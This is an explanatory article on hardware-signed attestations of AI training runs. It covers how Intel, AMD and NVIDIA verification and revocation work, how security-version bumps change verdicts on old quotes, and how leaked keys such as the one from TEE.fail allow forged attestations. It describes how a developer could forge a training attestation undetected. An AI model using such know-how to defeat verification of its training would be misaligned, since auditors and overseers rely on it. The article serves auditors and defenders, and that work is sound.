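# What happens to past AI training attestations when the secure hardware behind them is found to be flawed

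## What does a training attestation claim, and what must its reader trust?

A training attestation is a digitally signed statement that a particular machine-learning model came out of a particular training run. Security hardware inside the processor signs the statement, which ties together short fingerprints of the training code, data, settings and resulting model weights. An outsider, such as a regulator or a customer, can use it to check a developer's account of how a model was made without seeing the data or the weights. The attestation is only about as trustworthy as the hardware that signed it. Researchers keep finding flaws in such hardware, and signing keys sometimes leak, so someone holding an attestation from two years ago may have to ask whether it still has any value as evidence. The answer depends on what the signature covers and which assumptions it relies on.

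### The hardware and its signature

A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the machine's owner and operating system. Intel's SGX isolates single programs, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate whole virtual machines. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer on the AMD design, lists three guarantees: the host's software cannot read the protected memory, it cannot alter that memory undetected, and the protected machine can prove to a remote party which code it started with. Availability is not among them, because whoever controls the power switch can always stop the run.

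The third guarantee rests on hashing. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short digest, which can stand in for the file because nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same digest. When an enclave starts, the hardware hashes its initial contents to produce a digest called the enclave's measurement. To attest, the hardware signs the measurement together with version numbers for the platform and the report-data field, a short field that the enclave fills as it likes. Intel calls the result a quote and AMD calls it a report. On TDX, the processor first authenticates the contents with an internal key, then a special quoting enclave checks them and adds a signature that outsiders can verify. Certificates from the manufacturer link the signing key to a genuine chip.

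*RFC 9334*, an Internet Engineering Task Force architecture document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives the usual names for the parties. The attester is the machine that produces the evidence, here the server that runs the training. The endorser, normally the chip manufacturer, vouches that the attester can produce sound evidence. The verifier checks the evidence against those endorsements and against reference values, which are measurements of code that somebody has already judged acceptable. The relying party, such as an auditor, acts on the verifier's result. One organisation can fill several of these roles.

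The device signs the evidence, and the verifier signs the result, which is a separate document. An auditor who kept only the verifier's "passed" result from an old training run has no evidence to appraise again if the chip is later found to be flawed.

### One run, step by step

Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *LAMINATOR*, built a framework that attests several stages of a model's life with Intel SGX. Its training enclave works like this:

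1. Before launch, a tool hashes the training script, the PyTorch library and every other program file the enclave needs, and folds the digests into the enclave's measurement. Changing one line of the script changes the measurement.
2. The enclave reads the dataset, the description of the model's architecture and the training configuration. A modified file-opening routine hashes each file while copying it into protected memory, so the host cannot feed one file to the hash and another to the training loop.
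3. Training runs inside the enclave.
4. The enclave hashes the finished weights.
5. The enclave writes a digest of its output statement into the report-data field, and the platform signs.

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, extend the scheme to language models and add a label for the operation and a challenge value supplied by whoever requested the run. Put together, and simplified a little, the signed statement looks like this:

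```
W = Train(D, A, T)
d = ( "training", c, h(D), h(A), h(T), h(W) )
R = Sign_k( m, v, h(d) )
```

Here *D* is the data, *A* the architecture, *T* the configuration, *W* the weights, *h* the hash function, *c* the challenge, *m* the measurement, *v* the platform's version numbers and *k* the signing key. For a language model, the list *d* also includes a digest of the tokenizer, the component that splits text into units. The outer hash shortens the list to fit the report-data field. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) uses the same construction to certify software audits and supplies *d* with the signed report, because the list can't be read from the single digest in the report.

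The hardware signs the fact that an enclave with measurement *m* placed a certain value in the report-data field. The signature does not cover the first line of the formula or show that any training took place. To conclude that these weights came from this data, the reader must know what the code behind *m* does, and in particular that it fills the field only after it has trained a model. Duddu and colleagues state this condition as a requirement that the enclave produce quotes only for the specific computation. A training attestation is therefore an inference from the identity of a program, and a flaw in either the program or the chip can make it wrong.

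Large datasets complicate the second step because they do not fit into protected memory. The enclave has to fetch records in random order throughout the run from a disk that the host controls. Chantasantitam and colleagues hash each record together with its index as it is read, turn each hash into a number in a finite field, and multiply the numbers together. Multiplication gives the same product in any order, so two runs that shuffle the same dataset differently end with the same digest. The digest changes if the host serves record 12 in place of record 7. Because the digest identifies the records the run read but not their order, a reader who cares about the order also needs the random seed.

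Training on graphics processors (GPUs) adds a second attestation. In the same system, an NVIDIA H100 signs a token describing its firmware and configuration, and the enclave includes that token in the evidence. An encrypted session ties the GPU to the enclave for the length of the run. RFC 9334 calls this arrangement a composite device, whose trustworthiness depends on the appraisal of every part. The reader therefore relies on two manufacturers, two sets of keys and two sets of reference values.

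### What existing systems bind, and what they leave out

Laminator produces "property cards", which are machine-readable versions of the model cards and datasheets that companies already publish, with a signature behind each entry. One enclave attests to the make-up of a dataset, another to the training, a third to the accuracy or fairness of the finished model on a test set, and a fourth to a single answer from the deployed model. The digest of the dataset links the first two attestations, and the digest of the weights links the last three. A verifier can therefore chain them and conclude that a given answer came from a model with known accuracy, trained on data with known proportions. If only the training attestation fails, the verifier can still rely on the accuracy figure but can no longer connect the model to its training data.

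In the small experiments published so far, attestation added little time to training. On Laminator's longest run, about 59 hours of training a text classifier, producing the attestation took roughly 20 milliseconds. In Laminator's successor, Chantasantitam and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, and measured 5.6% extra time when the dataset stayed on disk and almost none when it fitted in memory. Laminator used no GPU. Its successor used one, and leaves training across many machines to future work, including what happens when one node is corrupt. A frontier model trains on thousands of accelerators, so its attestation would presumably be a large bundle of reports, and none of these papers shows how to appraise one.

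Other proposals would record more about each run. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists dataset versions and sampling policy, code commits, exact library versions, optimizer settings and hashed random seeds, accelerator and driver versions, and start and end times. Any of these could go into the list *d*. A longer list gives a later reader more to check, if somebody kept the underlying files.

The measurement describes the enclave only as it was at startup, and adding more fields does not fix that. If an attacker exploits a bug in PyTorch halfway through and swaps the weights in memory before the enclave hashes them, the measurement stays the same and the signature still verifies. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) addresses this gap with EVOLVE, a system that rewrites the program so that nearly every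 memory write, and every function call whose target is chosen at run time, first passes through a small monitor. The monitor keeps four flags, which record whether the requested operation began, whether it finished, whether the protected areas and the output stayed free of writes by unauthorised code, and whether every call went where it should. The report-data field then carries the input, the output, the flags and the challenge, and a verifier accepts the output only if all four flags equal 1.

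EVOLVE does not yet cover training. It was tested on decision trees and small neural networks answering single queries, where it multiplied the time per request by 1.07 and 2.13 on average. Its monitor cannot detect writes that happen on a GPU, where a large training run does nearly all its work. For now, a GPU training attestation shows which program started, what it read and what it reported at the end, but the reader must assume that the program behaved as written in between.

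Even a sound training attestation has two further gaps that are not engineering problems. First, it does not show whether the developer did other training runs. Imamura points out that a developer can run many attested audits and publish only the flattering ones, and the same is true of training. Second, it does not show where the data came from. Laminator leaves that to certificates from outside bodies, whose word the reader has to trust.

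### Why a stored attestation is different

Most attestation supports an immediate decision. In one example from RFC 9334, a bank's server refuses to deal with a machine in an unknown state. The bank sends a nonce, a fresh and unpredictable number, and the machine signs it along with its measurement. The bank then accepts or rejects the machine and has little further use for the evidence. If the chip is later found to be flawed, the bank tightens its policy and requests new evidence.

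Once a training run has finished, it can't respond to a new challenge from a verifier, so Chantasantitam and colleagues require that training attestation work without any exchange with the verifier. An initiator requests the run, receives the signed result and passes it to verifiers, possibly much later. Schnabl and colleagues (2025) attest safety benchmarks in a similar way in *Attestable Audits*, and publish some of their attestations to a transparency log, a public record that third parties can consult afterwards.

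A nonce loses most of its value as a report ages. As Birkholz and colleagues explain, a matching nonce shows that the attester signed after somebody generated the nonce, which sets a lower bound on the signing date. Suppose an auditor issued a nonce in March 2026 and a report containing it surfaces in 2029. The signature is no older than March 2026, but someone who had just extracted the key and found the old nonce in a file could have made it a week before the report surfaced. To rule this out, the auditor needs an upper bound from an outside source, such as a log that received the report at the time. The enclave usually can't supply one because, as RFC 9334 notes, many TEEs have access only to a clock outside the protected area, which they cannot trust. A start or end time in the signed list may therefore be only a time the host supplied.

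The reader of a training attestation must also trust that the machine stayed sound for the whole run, which may last weeks. The attestation is signed once, at the end, and the reader takes it to cover everything since launch. A bank, by contrast, needs the machine to be sound only at about the time it requests an attestation.

### What the reader takes on trust

The first assumption is that the signing key is secret. Whoever holds a working key can sign any list of digests, including one for a run that never took place, and the forgery will pass every mathematical check. Asad and colleagues report that researchers have already extracted the root attestation secret from first-generation SEV-SNP processors by chaining firmware vulnerabilities, which made forged reports possible on those processors. The damage from a leaked key depends on the verifier's policy. If the policy accepts any genuine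 chip from the manufacturer, one extracted key is enough to forge a report for any run, wherever that chip is located. A verifier who trusts only a list of particular machines is less exposed. Duddu and colleagues leave the protection of keys to the manufacturer. The successor to their work gives a computer-checked proof of its protocol, but the proof assumes that the platform is sound, and a hardware flaw breaks that assumption.

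The reader also assumes that isolation held for the whole run. This assumption fits training attestations poorly, because the hardware's designers meant to protect a tenant from a cloud company's software. Asad and colleagues state that the protection still depends on whoever physically hosts the machine not attaching probes to it. A developer who trains in its own data centre is that host, and its claims are the ones the auditor wants to test. Practical attacks on the memory bus exist, including TEE.Fail, Battering RAM and BadRAM, which are named in the primer. Chantasantitam's group puts physical attacks out of scope in both of its frameworks. A developer who rents machines from an independent cloud company gives the auditor somewhat better grounds for trust, as long as the two do not collude.

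The attestation of a training script can be genuine even if the script contains a backdoor or wrongly implements a privacy technique it claims to apply, because a measurement is, in the primer's words, "identity, not behavior". An auditor who can read the source and rebuild it bit for bit can judge what *m* stands for. With proprietary code, Imamura observes, the verifier learns only that something with this digest is running, and has to trust whoever supplied the reference value for the rest. The trusted computing base, meaning everything that must work correctly for the guarantees to hold, also includes the compilers and libraries behind the measured program.

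Finally, the reader must trust the manufacturer to issue correct collateral and keep it up to date. Collateral is the set of certificates, revocation lists and tables of acceptable versions that a verifier checks the signature against. The manufacturer revises it as flaws come to light, so a signed report can pass in one year and fail in the next even though the report itself hasn't changed.

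## How does a security-version bump change the verdict on an attestation?

Manufacturers revise their collateral through a process called trusted computing base (TCB) recovery. When somebody finds a flaw in a TCB component, the vendor ships a fix, raises that component's security version number (SVN), and publishes new data so that verifiers can tell fixed machines from unfixed ones. *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, a notice by Scott_R_Intel on Intel's SGX forum, describes an SVN as a value for a component's "security worthiness". Processors also check the SVN before loading new microcode, the low-level code that implements their instructions. They refuse microcode with a lower SVN than the current one, so an attacker can't simply reinstall an old version with a known flaw.

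A machine still in service passes verification again once its owner installs the fix, obtains a new certificate and has the machine sign a new quote. A finished training run has only its old quote, which records the version numbers at the time of signing, so TCB recovery can only change how verifiers grade that quote.

### How Intel's comparison works

The verifier needs the quote and two other documents. One is the certificate for the platform's Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), which certifies the key that signed the quote. The certificate lists sixteen security version numbers (SVNs) for the processor's components and a seventeenth, the PCESVN, for the enclave that certifies the quoting key. The other document is TCB Info, a file that Intel signs for each processor model. It consists mainly of a list called tcbLevels, in which each level has a set of minimum SVNs, a date and a verdict,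 the tcbStatus.

A TDX quote adds sixteen numbers of its own. Two of them describe the TDX module, the Intel-signed software that stands between the host and the protected virtual machines. As Intel sets out the comparison in the reference for its certification service, it runs roughly like this for current modules:

```
platform = "not supported"
for level in tcbLevels:                          # strictest first
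    if  cert.svn[1..16]  >= level.sgx[1..16]     # every entry
    and cert.pcesvn      >= level.pcesvn
    and quote.tdx[2..15] >= level.tdx[2..15]:    # every entry
        platform = level.tcbStatus
        stop

module = "not supported"
for level in moduleLevels[ quote.tdx[1] ]:       # major version
    if quote.tdx[0] >= level.isvsvn:             # module's SVN
        module = level.tcbStatus
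        stop
```

The first level that the machine fully satisfies decides the status. Every entry has to reach its minimum, so one old component is enough to fail a level even if the other fifteen are current. In the sample file in Intel's reference, the top level requires a PCESVN of at least 11 and has the status UpToDate. The next level requires only 5, keeps every other minimum the same, and has the status OutOfDate. A machine with a PCESVN of 9 fails the top level but satisfies the second, so its status is OutOfDate. A machine with a PCESVN of 4 satisfies neither, and Intel treats its level as unsupported.

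The verifier also looks up the quoting enclave in a similar list. A TDX quote therefore gets three statuses, and a cautious verifier takes the worst of them as its verdict. For an SGX quote, the verifier skips the steps that involve TDX numbers.

Intel uses seven statuses for platforms:

| tcbStatus | What it means |
|---|---|
| UpToDate | The platform has every fix that Intel currently enforces |
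| SWHardeningNeeded | The platform is current, but the enclave's own code may need extra protection |
| ConfigurationNeeded | The platform is current, but one of its settings may need changing |
| ConfigurationAndSWHardeningNeeded | Both of the conditions above apply |
| OutOfDate | The platform lacks at least one enforced fix |
| OutOfDateConfigurationNeeded | The platform lacks a fix, and a setting may need changing |
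| Revoked | Intel considers the platform untrustworthy |

TDX modules and quoting enclaves can only be UpToDate, OutOfDate or Revoked.

In this table, Intel "enforces" a fix when attestation can detect whether the fix is present and the result depends on it. If Intel has published a fix but doesn't yet enforce it, a machine without that fix can still be UpToDate. A level can't be UpToDate if Intel has published advisories after the level's date (its tcbDate) and now enforces their fixes.

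The middle statuses depend on how the owner set up the machine. Intel's technical notes on SGX attestation list settings that lead to ConfigurationNeeded, such as leaving hyper-threading on, which lets two threads share one core. SWHardeningNeeded is harder to resolve, because Intel doesn't supply the data a verifier would need to tell whether the enclave's developers added the recommended protections. For a training attestation, an auditor who has the source code behind the measurement can check whether the protections are there.

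### Which edition of the rules applies

Intel gives each edition of the rules a number, tcbEvaluationDataNumber, which goes up with each TCB recovery and is the same across all processor models. People usually refer to an edition by its recovery, so TCB-R 20 is edition number 20.

A verifier that downloads TCB Info can request an edition by number or use one of two settings. The "early" setting returns the newest edition, normally from the day Intel discloses the flaws. The "standard" setting, which is the default, returns an older edition, commonly 12 months behind. Intel delays the standard edition because if every unpatched machine became OutOfDate on the day of disclosure, a service that accepts only up-to-date machines might lock out a large share of its users. The delay also lets an operator put off patching for most of a year without failing a default check.

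Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation*, the company's public guidance for operators, gives these dates:

| Recovery | Technologies in scope | "Early" from | "Standard" from |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCB-R 19 | SGX and TDX | 13 May 2025 | 13 May 2026 |
| TCB-R 20 | SGX and TDX | 12 August 2025 | 12 August 2026 |
| TCB-R 21 | TDX only | 10 February 2026 | 10 February 2027 |

Because TCB-R 21 covers only TDX, it doesn't affect an attestation from an SGX training enclave such as Laminator's.

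Several recoveries can fall within one 12-month delay. On 1 March 2026, for example, "early" returned TCB-R 21 while "standard" still returned an edition older than TCB-R 19. A verifier who wanted TCB-R 19 or 20 that day had to request it by number. Scott_R_Intel explains that Intel added numbered requests for this situation.

Intel's service accepts requests for an edition by number, but only for editions between the current "standard" and the current "early". For anything older it returns the error "410 Gone". Under that rule, TCB-R 19 has been unavailable since 12 August 2026, and TCB-R 20 will become unavailable on 10 February 2027. An auditor who wants to show in 2028 that a quote once passed under TCB-R 20 will need a saved copy of the signed file.

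The edition number alone is not a sufficient record either, because Intel sometimes corrects an edition after publishing it. In *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*, Scott_R_Intel admitted that the TCB-R 19 data had been "over-enforcing" since mid-May 2025. For some processors, the files required microcode delivered in the BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine, when microcode loaded by the operating system should have been enough. Intel scheduled the correction for 8 August. For about twelve weeks, verifiers using the "early" setting gave some properly patched machines a worse status than they should have. The edition number remained 19 after the correction. The signed file includes an issue date, so a saved copy shows which version of the edition a verifier used.

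Verification results saved before late 2025 may list the reasons for a status incompletely. Intel reports that its verification library could leave out some advisory identifiers, the codes that point to those reasons, when they concerned the TDX module. The statuses themselves were correct, and Intel fixed the library in a release in late 2025.

A verdict can also turn negative when nobody has found a new flaw in the chip. Intel stops assessing a processor for vulnerabilities at the end of its servicing lifetime. From the next TCB recovery onward, such a platform gets no positive result under the newest edition, according to Intel's note accompanying the affected files. Any training attestation will reach that point if kept long enough. The auditor then has to find out whether the status reflects a known flaw or just the processor's age.

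### One quote under different rules

Suppose a developer finished a training run in November 2025 on a server with a 5th-generation Intel Xeon processor and TDX module 1.5.16. The server's BIOS contained the microcode Intel had released that August, and every other component and setting was in order. The developer filed the quote, and an auditor is now checking it.

For this processor, TCB-R 20 requires module 1.5.16 and the newer microcode in the BIOS. The server had both, so the verdict is UpToDate. If the operator had updated the module but not the BIOS, the platform comparison would have failed, and the quote would have been OutOfDate under TCB-R 20 from the day the server signed it.

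TCB-R 21 raises the required module version to 1.5.24. The quote still passes the platform comparison, but its module SVN is now too low, so both the module's status and the verdict are OutOfDate.

With the "standard" setting, the verdict depends on the date of the check. The quote passes under TCB-R 20, the default edition since 12 August 2026, and under the older edition that was the default before it, which had lower minimums for this processor. If Intel keeps to its schedule, the default moves to TCB-R 21 on 10 February 2027 at around 11 p.m. Pacific time, and the same quote fails from then on.

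| Rules | Required TDX module | Verdict on the quote |
|---|---|---|
| TCB-R 20 | 1.5.16 | UpToDate |
| TCB-R 21 through "early" | 1.5.24 | OutOfDate |
| "Standard" before 10 February 2027 | 1.5.16 or older | UpToDate |
| "Standard" after the switch on 10 February 2027 | 1.5.24 | OutOfDate |

Two auditors who check this quote in December 2026 with the same software can therefore reach opposite verdicts, without either making a mistake, if only one of them sets a parameter to "early". An audit report that gives a status without naming the edition used is almost useless for comparison.

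The flaws that led to the higher requirement were in the module all along. Intel's advisory INTEL-SA-01397 (2026) lists six of them, affecting modules up to 1.5.20 on this processor. The most serious is a race condition, a bug that depends on the timing of two operations. It could let privileged software on the host gain further privileges, with a high impact on the secrecy and integrity of what the module protects. When the attestation covers AI training, that software may belong to the developer whose claim the auditor is checking.

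Researchers at Google found five of the six flaws. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) dates their review with Intel to the second and third quarters of 2025. Both companies therefore presumably knew of at least some of these flaws in November 2025, when a check of the quote under the strictest rules available would have returned UpToDate. In coordinated disclosure, a vendor normally keeps quiet about a flaw until a fix is ready, and attestation data follows the published fixes. An UpToDate result in November 2025 meant that the server had the fixes Intel was enforcing, but the module could still have had known flaws.

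### After TCB-R 21

A server can again be UpToDate while it has publicly known flaws. On 11 August 2026, in advisory INTEL-SA-01436, Intel (2026) disclosed three more flaws in the TDX module, including an authentication error with a high potential impact on secrecy and integrity. On 4th- and 5th-generation Xeons, the flaws affect module 1.5.28 and everything earlier, which includes 1.5.24, the version that satisfies TCB-R 21.

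Intel recommended an update in that advisory but did not mention a TCB recovery, as it has in others. In the advisory for one of the module flaws behind TCB-R 20, Intel announced a planned recovery and warned that attestation responses would change. On the same August day as INTEL-SA-01436, Intel (2026) also published INTEL-SA-01404, about a medium-severity information leak in Xeon 6 processors, and wrote that a recovery "is planned", without giving a date.

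That sentence is the clearest public sign of a successor to TCB-R 21, the last entry in Intel's schedule as of mid-2026, but it doesn't establish whether the next edition will also require a fixed module on 5th-generation Xeons. More fixes are coming either way. *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reported critical flaws in Intel's TDX software among the November 2026 disclosures. For now, an auditor who relies on tcbStatus alone will miss the August flaws, because finding them requires comparing module versions with the advisories by hand.

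### AMD's version numbers and single bits

An AMD report contains a TCB version, a set of version numbers for components including the boot loader, the SEV-SNP firmware, the microcode, and the operating system of the security processor, the small processor on the chip that signs reports. (AMD confusingly labels the operating system's number "TEE".) The chip derives its signing key, the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key, partly from these numbers, so each key belongs to one chip at one TCB version and has its own certificate. After a firmware update, the chip signs with a different key, but old reports still verify against the old certificate, which states the old version.

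AMD has no counterpart to Intel's tcbStatus. It publishes minimum version numbers in its security bulletins, and each verifier has to write them into its own policy. The verdict on an AMD report therefore changes when the verifier edits that policy, not on a scheduled date, and a verifier that never reads the bulletins will pass vulnerable machines indefinitely.

The minimums take some care to apply. In May 2026, AMD (2026) disclosed two flaws that researchers at ETH Zurich had found, in registers that lacked a protective lock. One of them could let an administrator of the host run code on the security processor. The other affects three generations of server processors, and AMD points verifiers to a different component in each:

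| Processor series | Minimum that shows the fix |
|---|---|
| EPYC 7003 ("Milan") | SEV-SNP firmware at 0x1D |
| EPYC 8004 and 9004 ("Genoa" and relatives) | Boot loader at 0xC |
| EPYC 9005 ("Turin") | Security processor's operating system at 0x2 |

AMD had sent these fixes to computer makers in November and December 2025, about five months before the disclosure. A training report from early 2026 may therefore already show the fixed versions, even though the flaws were not yet public when the chip signed it. If so, the older report can pass an auditor's check against the May minimums.

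A low security version number in an attestation does not prove that the machine was unpatched. In early 2025, AMD disclosed that an error in a signature check could let an administrator load malicious microcode. New microcode fixed the error, but some platforms also needed new SEV firmware before their attestation reports could show the fix. A machine could in principle have had the protective microcode even though its attestation did not show it.

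Some fixes show up in a single bit instead of a version number. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (AMD-SB-3033, 2026) describes an attack that could run an intruder's code on the security processor. AMD tells verifiers to look for the fix in bit 5 of the report's platform-information field. According to a footnote, the firmware package for the Milan series left the boot loader's version unchanged, so a policy that compares only boot-loader versions can't separate fixed Milan machines from unfixed ones. On Milan, the fix for the ETH Zurich flaw has both a version number and a flag, mitigation bit 4.

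AMD calls the fix in AMD-SB-3033 an extra layer of defence because the attack requires physical access, which puts it outside the SEV-SNP threat model. A developer that trains in its own data centre has that access, so bit 5 deserves more weight for training attestations than AMD's description suggests. The bit is little help with reports from before November 2025, when AMD released the first of these fixes.

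Physical attacks have already led AMD to add one other item to its attestation. Asad and colleagues describe a startup check for memory aliasing, a trick in which two addresses lead to the same physical memory. Current firmware reports in the attestation whether it completed that check. A policy for training attestations could also require a completed check, but it would then reject machines whose firmware is too old to run it.

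### NVIDIA's reference manifests

NVIDIA's verifier checks a GPU's measurements against reference values and doesn't rank versions. NVIDIA publishes a signed reference manifest for each GPU driver release and each firmware release, listing the measurements a correct installation should produce. The verifier reads the driver and firmware versions from the GPU's evidence, fetches the two corresponding manifests, and compares the GPU's measurements with them one by one.

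A match with the manifest shows that the GPU ran genuine NVIDIA software of the stated release, but not whether that release has since been found to be flawed. A driver with a known vulnerability still matches its manifest, so it passes verification unless NVIDIA revokes the manifest's certificate or the verifier sets a minimum version.

For a run that used both an Intel processor and NVIDIA GPUs, the verdicts on the two halves of the evidence can therefore change at different times. In the example above, the processor's quote becomes OutOfDate under the default rules in February 2027, while the GPU's evidence may keep matching for years. That continued match doesn't make the GPU half any safer, and the auditor has to get the missing information from NVIDIA's security bulletins.

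### Patch level and tampering

These checks all measure a machine's patch level at the time it signed, not whether anyone exploited a flaw. OutOfDate means that the server lacked a fix, and a server can lack a fix for years without being attacked.

In the Intel example, the auditor's evidence about the run changed when Intel published flaws that affect module 1.5.16, in February 2026 and again that August. From February on, the auditor knew that the host's software might have had a way into the protected machine during training. The switch of the default edition on 10 February 2027 adds no evidence about the run. A relying party that waits until that day to drop its confidence in the run is following Intel's schedule and has ignored the first warning for a year.

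Intel separates the attestation result, which considers only whether fixes are present, from the relying party's decision to trust the platform. In Intel's example, a relying party may decide to accept a platform that is out of date only because it lacks fixes for very minor issues. One of the flaws behind TCB-R 21 can only crash or stall a machine, which would interrupt a training run without changing the resulting weights, but the race condition threatens integrity. A missing fix for either one produces the same status, OutOfDate, so the auditor has to read the advisories and work out what each flaw would have let an attacker do.

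A single quote also gives version numbers for only one machine at one time, and training can last for weeks. With SGX, the operator has to shut down every enclave before the attested microcode version can rise, so it can't rise in the middle of a run. With TDX, according to Intel's guidance, an operator whose host software supports it can replace the TDX module while the machine keeps running. A long run could therefore start on a vulnerable module and finish on a fixed one. An auditor who wants to rule that out should ask for quotes from both the start and the end of the run.

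## How are leaked keys revoked, and how quickly does trust end in practice?

Raising a security version number does little about a stolen key. If somebody steals the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) of a fully patched server, the key's certificate still lists that patch level, so a verifier will grade any quote forged with the key UpToDate. The grade falls only when a later recovery raises the minimum version numbers, and it then also falls for every honest server at the same patch level. To end trust in the stolen key alone, the manufacturer has to revoke it by publishing a signed notice that verifiers should reject its certificate, whatever version numbers the certificate contains.

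Revocation can also hurt the key's rightful owner, because genuine quotes and forgeries trace back to the same certificate. Suppose a developer's server finished an honest training run in June and a thief copied its key in September. Revoking the certificate also invalidates the June attestation, unless the verifier can take dates into account.

### What each manufacturer can revoke

Intel maintains three certificate revocation lists (CRLs), which Intel (2020) laid out in a specification for its SGX certificates:

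| List | What it can revoke | What stops verifying |
|---|---|---|
| Platform CA list | PCK certificates of multi-processor platforms | One machine at one patch level |
| Processor CA list | PCK certificates of single-processor platforms | One machine at one patch level |
| Root CA list | The authorities that issue PCK certificates, and the certificate that signs TCB Info | Every machine under that authority, or every TCB Info file with that signature |

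A machine has a different PCK, with its own certificate, at each patch level, so Intel has to revoke all of that machine's certificates to shut it out completely. A PCK certificate is valid for about seven years, and a stolen key can stay useful for years if nobody revokes it.

Whether a revoked machine can return depends on what Intel revoked. Multi-processor servers get their certificates through a registration service, and Intel documents an error for requests involving an "invalid or revoked processor package", so a server whose processor Intel has revoked can't simply register again. If Intel has revoked only certificates, the owner can run an "SGX factory reset" in the BIOS, which generates new platform keys. An engineer at Ritual, a blockchain company, explains in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* that the reset also gives the machine a new platform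 identity. The reset doesn't restore trust in attestations the machine signed under its old identity.

AMD publishes one revocation list for each processor product, such as the EPYC 7003 "Milan" series, according to the IETF wiki page *AMD Key Distribution Service*. In *Verifying AMD SEV-SNP attestation in an air-gapped environment*, a guide from the security software company Anjuna, the verifier follows the chain from the chip's own certificate through an intermediate key to AMD's root key and confirms that AMD has revoked none of the certificates. Revoking the intermediate key would be a drastic response to one leak, because every chip in the product line would stop verifying. AMD looks up chip certificates by hardware ID, so a verifier that knows a compromised chip's ID can refuse that chip alone, without waiting for AMD.

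AMD's signing keys change with the firmware version, so a chip whose key has leaked can normally update and get a certificate for a new key. This doesn't work if the attacker has the secret from which the chip derives all of its keys. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted this secret, the root seed, from a Milan processor using software alone. Anyone who has the seed should be able to compute the chip's key for any firmware version, including a fully patched one. Updating the chip therefore doesn't restore trust in it, and the safe course is to reject the chip whatever firmware it runs.

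NVIDIA's verifier uses an online query, the Online Certificate Status Protocol, instead of a downloaded list. It checks the certificates behind the GPU's identity key and the reference manifests, and receives a signed response of "good", "revoked" or "unknown" for each. NVIDIA can therefore withdraw trust from a GPU or from a whole driver or firmware release. It can also put a certificate on hold and later lift the hold. A leaked GPU identity key is harder to recover from, because NVIDIA fixes the key in the chip at manufacture and there is presumably no new key to certify. Each response gives only the certificate's status at the time of the query, so an auditor who wants to show in 2029 that a GPU's certificate was good in 2026 needs the signed response from 2026.

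### The forged attestations of November 2025

On 28 October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company published TEE.fail, a physical attack that can extract a PCK from a current Intel server. They also built a bot that produced fake attestations, signed with a genuine Intel key, that no version check could catch.

Intel revoked the key and, in a notice on its SGX forum, told verifiers to make sure their copy of the PCK revocation list dated from after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November. Intel wrote that, with the updated list, quotes from the bot "should now" fail, whether they claimed to come from SGX or TDX. Every download link in the notice led to the Platform CA list, so the key evidently came from a machine that Intel certifies as a multi-processor platform.

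One verification tool still accepted the forgeries. The researchers had supplied it as a sample with the bot, in a zip file that included a saved copy of the revocation list. The tool's calculations were correct, but Intel warned that it would keep accepting the bot's quotes because nobody had updated that copy.

Saved revocation lists are common in ordinary deployments too. Intel's *API Specification for PCCS* describes a caching service that a data centre can run for its own machines, which also supplies the PCK revocation list. On networks without internet access, Anjuna's customers load AMD's list into the verifier's cache by hand. Intel's lists include a date for the next update, and a verifier may reasonably treat its saved copy as current until then. Verifiers therefore start applying a revocation at different times, and some never apply it.

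It is good practice to archive an attestation with the certificates and revocation lists that applied when it was signed. But an auditor who later rechecks an old training run using only those archived files will still accept a key that Intel has since revoked. The check also has to use a freshly downloaded revocation list.

Twelve days passed between the publication of TEE.fail and the cut-off in Intel's notice. This is close to the best case for revocation, because academics extracted the key, reported their work to Intel and then announced it publicly. The revocation covered only that key and left the underlying weakness in place. In its announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel kept to its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD takes the same position on another physical attack in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* and plans no mitigation. If no fix is coming, no version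 number will separate safe machines from vulnerable ones, and manufacturers can only revoke individual keys as they learn of each leak.

### Leaks that nobody reports

A manufacturer can revoke a key only after somebody notices that it has leaked, and an attestation doesn't show that the key used to sign it was stolen. In its notice, Intel asks anyone who suspects misuse of a genuine key to report it to its security team, which suggests that Intel depends on outsiders to discover leaks.

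Outsiders are most likely to notice a leaked key when it is used heavily. For example, somebody may investigate if thousands of supposedly separate machines on a public network all present the same certificate. But a dishonest AI developer could extract a key from a server it owns, forge one training attestation and never use the key again. Nobody outside the company would have anything to report, so the certificate wouldn't be added to the revocation list. An auditor who finds that a certificate isn't on the list therefore learns only that the manufacturer knows of no leak.

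The theft can also come long before the forgery. Elod, in *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, a post on Intel's forum, points out that an attacker could extract the key while a machine is offline, months or years before its installation. A second-hand processor could arrive with its key already copied. Elod, who was assessing the problem for an employer, asked Intel four things:

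- which recovery mechanisms it officially supports after a PCK has leaked
- what the exact steps are, and whether any of them needs a full TCB recovery
- how long recovery takes, and when verifiers will start to reject what the stolen key has signed
- whether an operator could combine recovery with a physical inspection and then lock the machine away

The post had no replies as of 29 November 2025. The factory reset partly answers the first question because it gives the machine new keys. But TEE.fail works just as well on the new keys if the attacker can still reach the machine, which is why Elod's question about inspection and locks matters. The missing answer about timing is more serious for an auditor, because without it nobody can say how long after a reported theft a forged training attestation would still pass.

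Some blockchain projects that depend on attestation no longer wait for revocations. The Ritual engineer surveyed networks' responses to TEE.fail and an earlier attack of the same kind, and found that every network that published a response either already controlled which operators could join or added such controls afterwards. These networks keep a list of accepted machines. Intel has specified a more general version, the Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which a data centre's operator signs a statement that it has custody of a particular machine. After a factory reset the old endorsement no longer matches, so quotes forged under the old identity fail when checked against the current endorsement. According to the same essay, the tools for it have not shipped.

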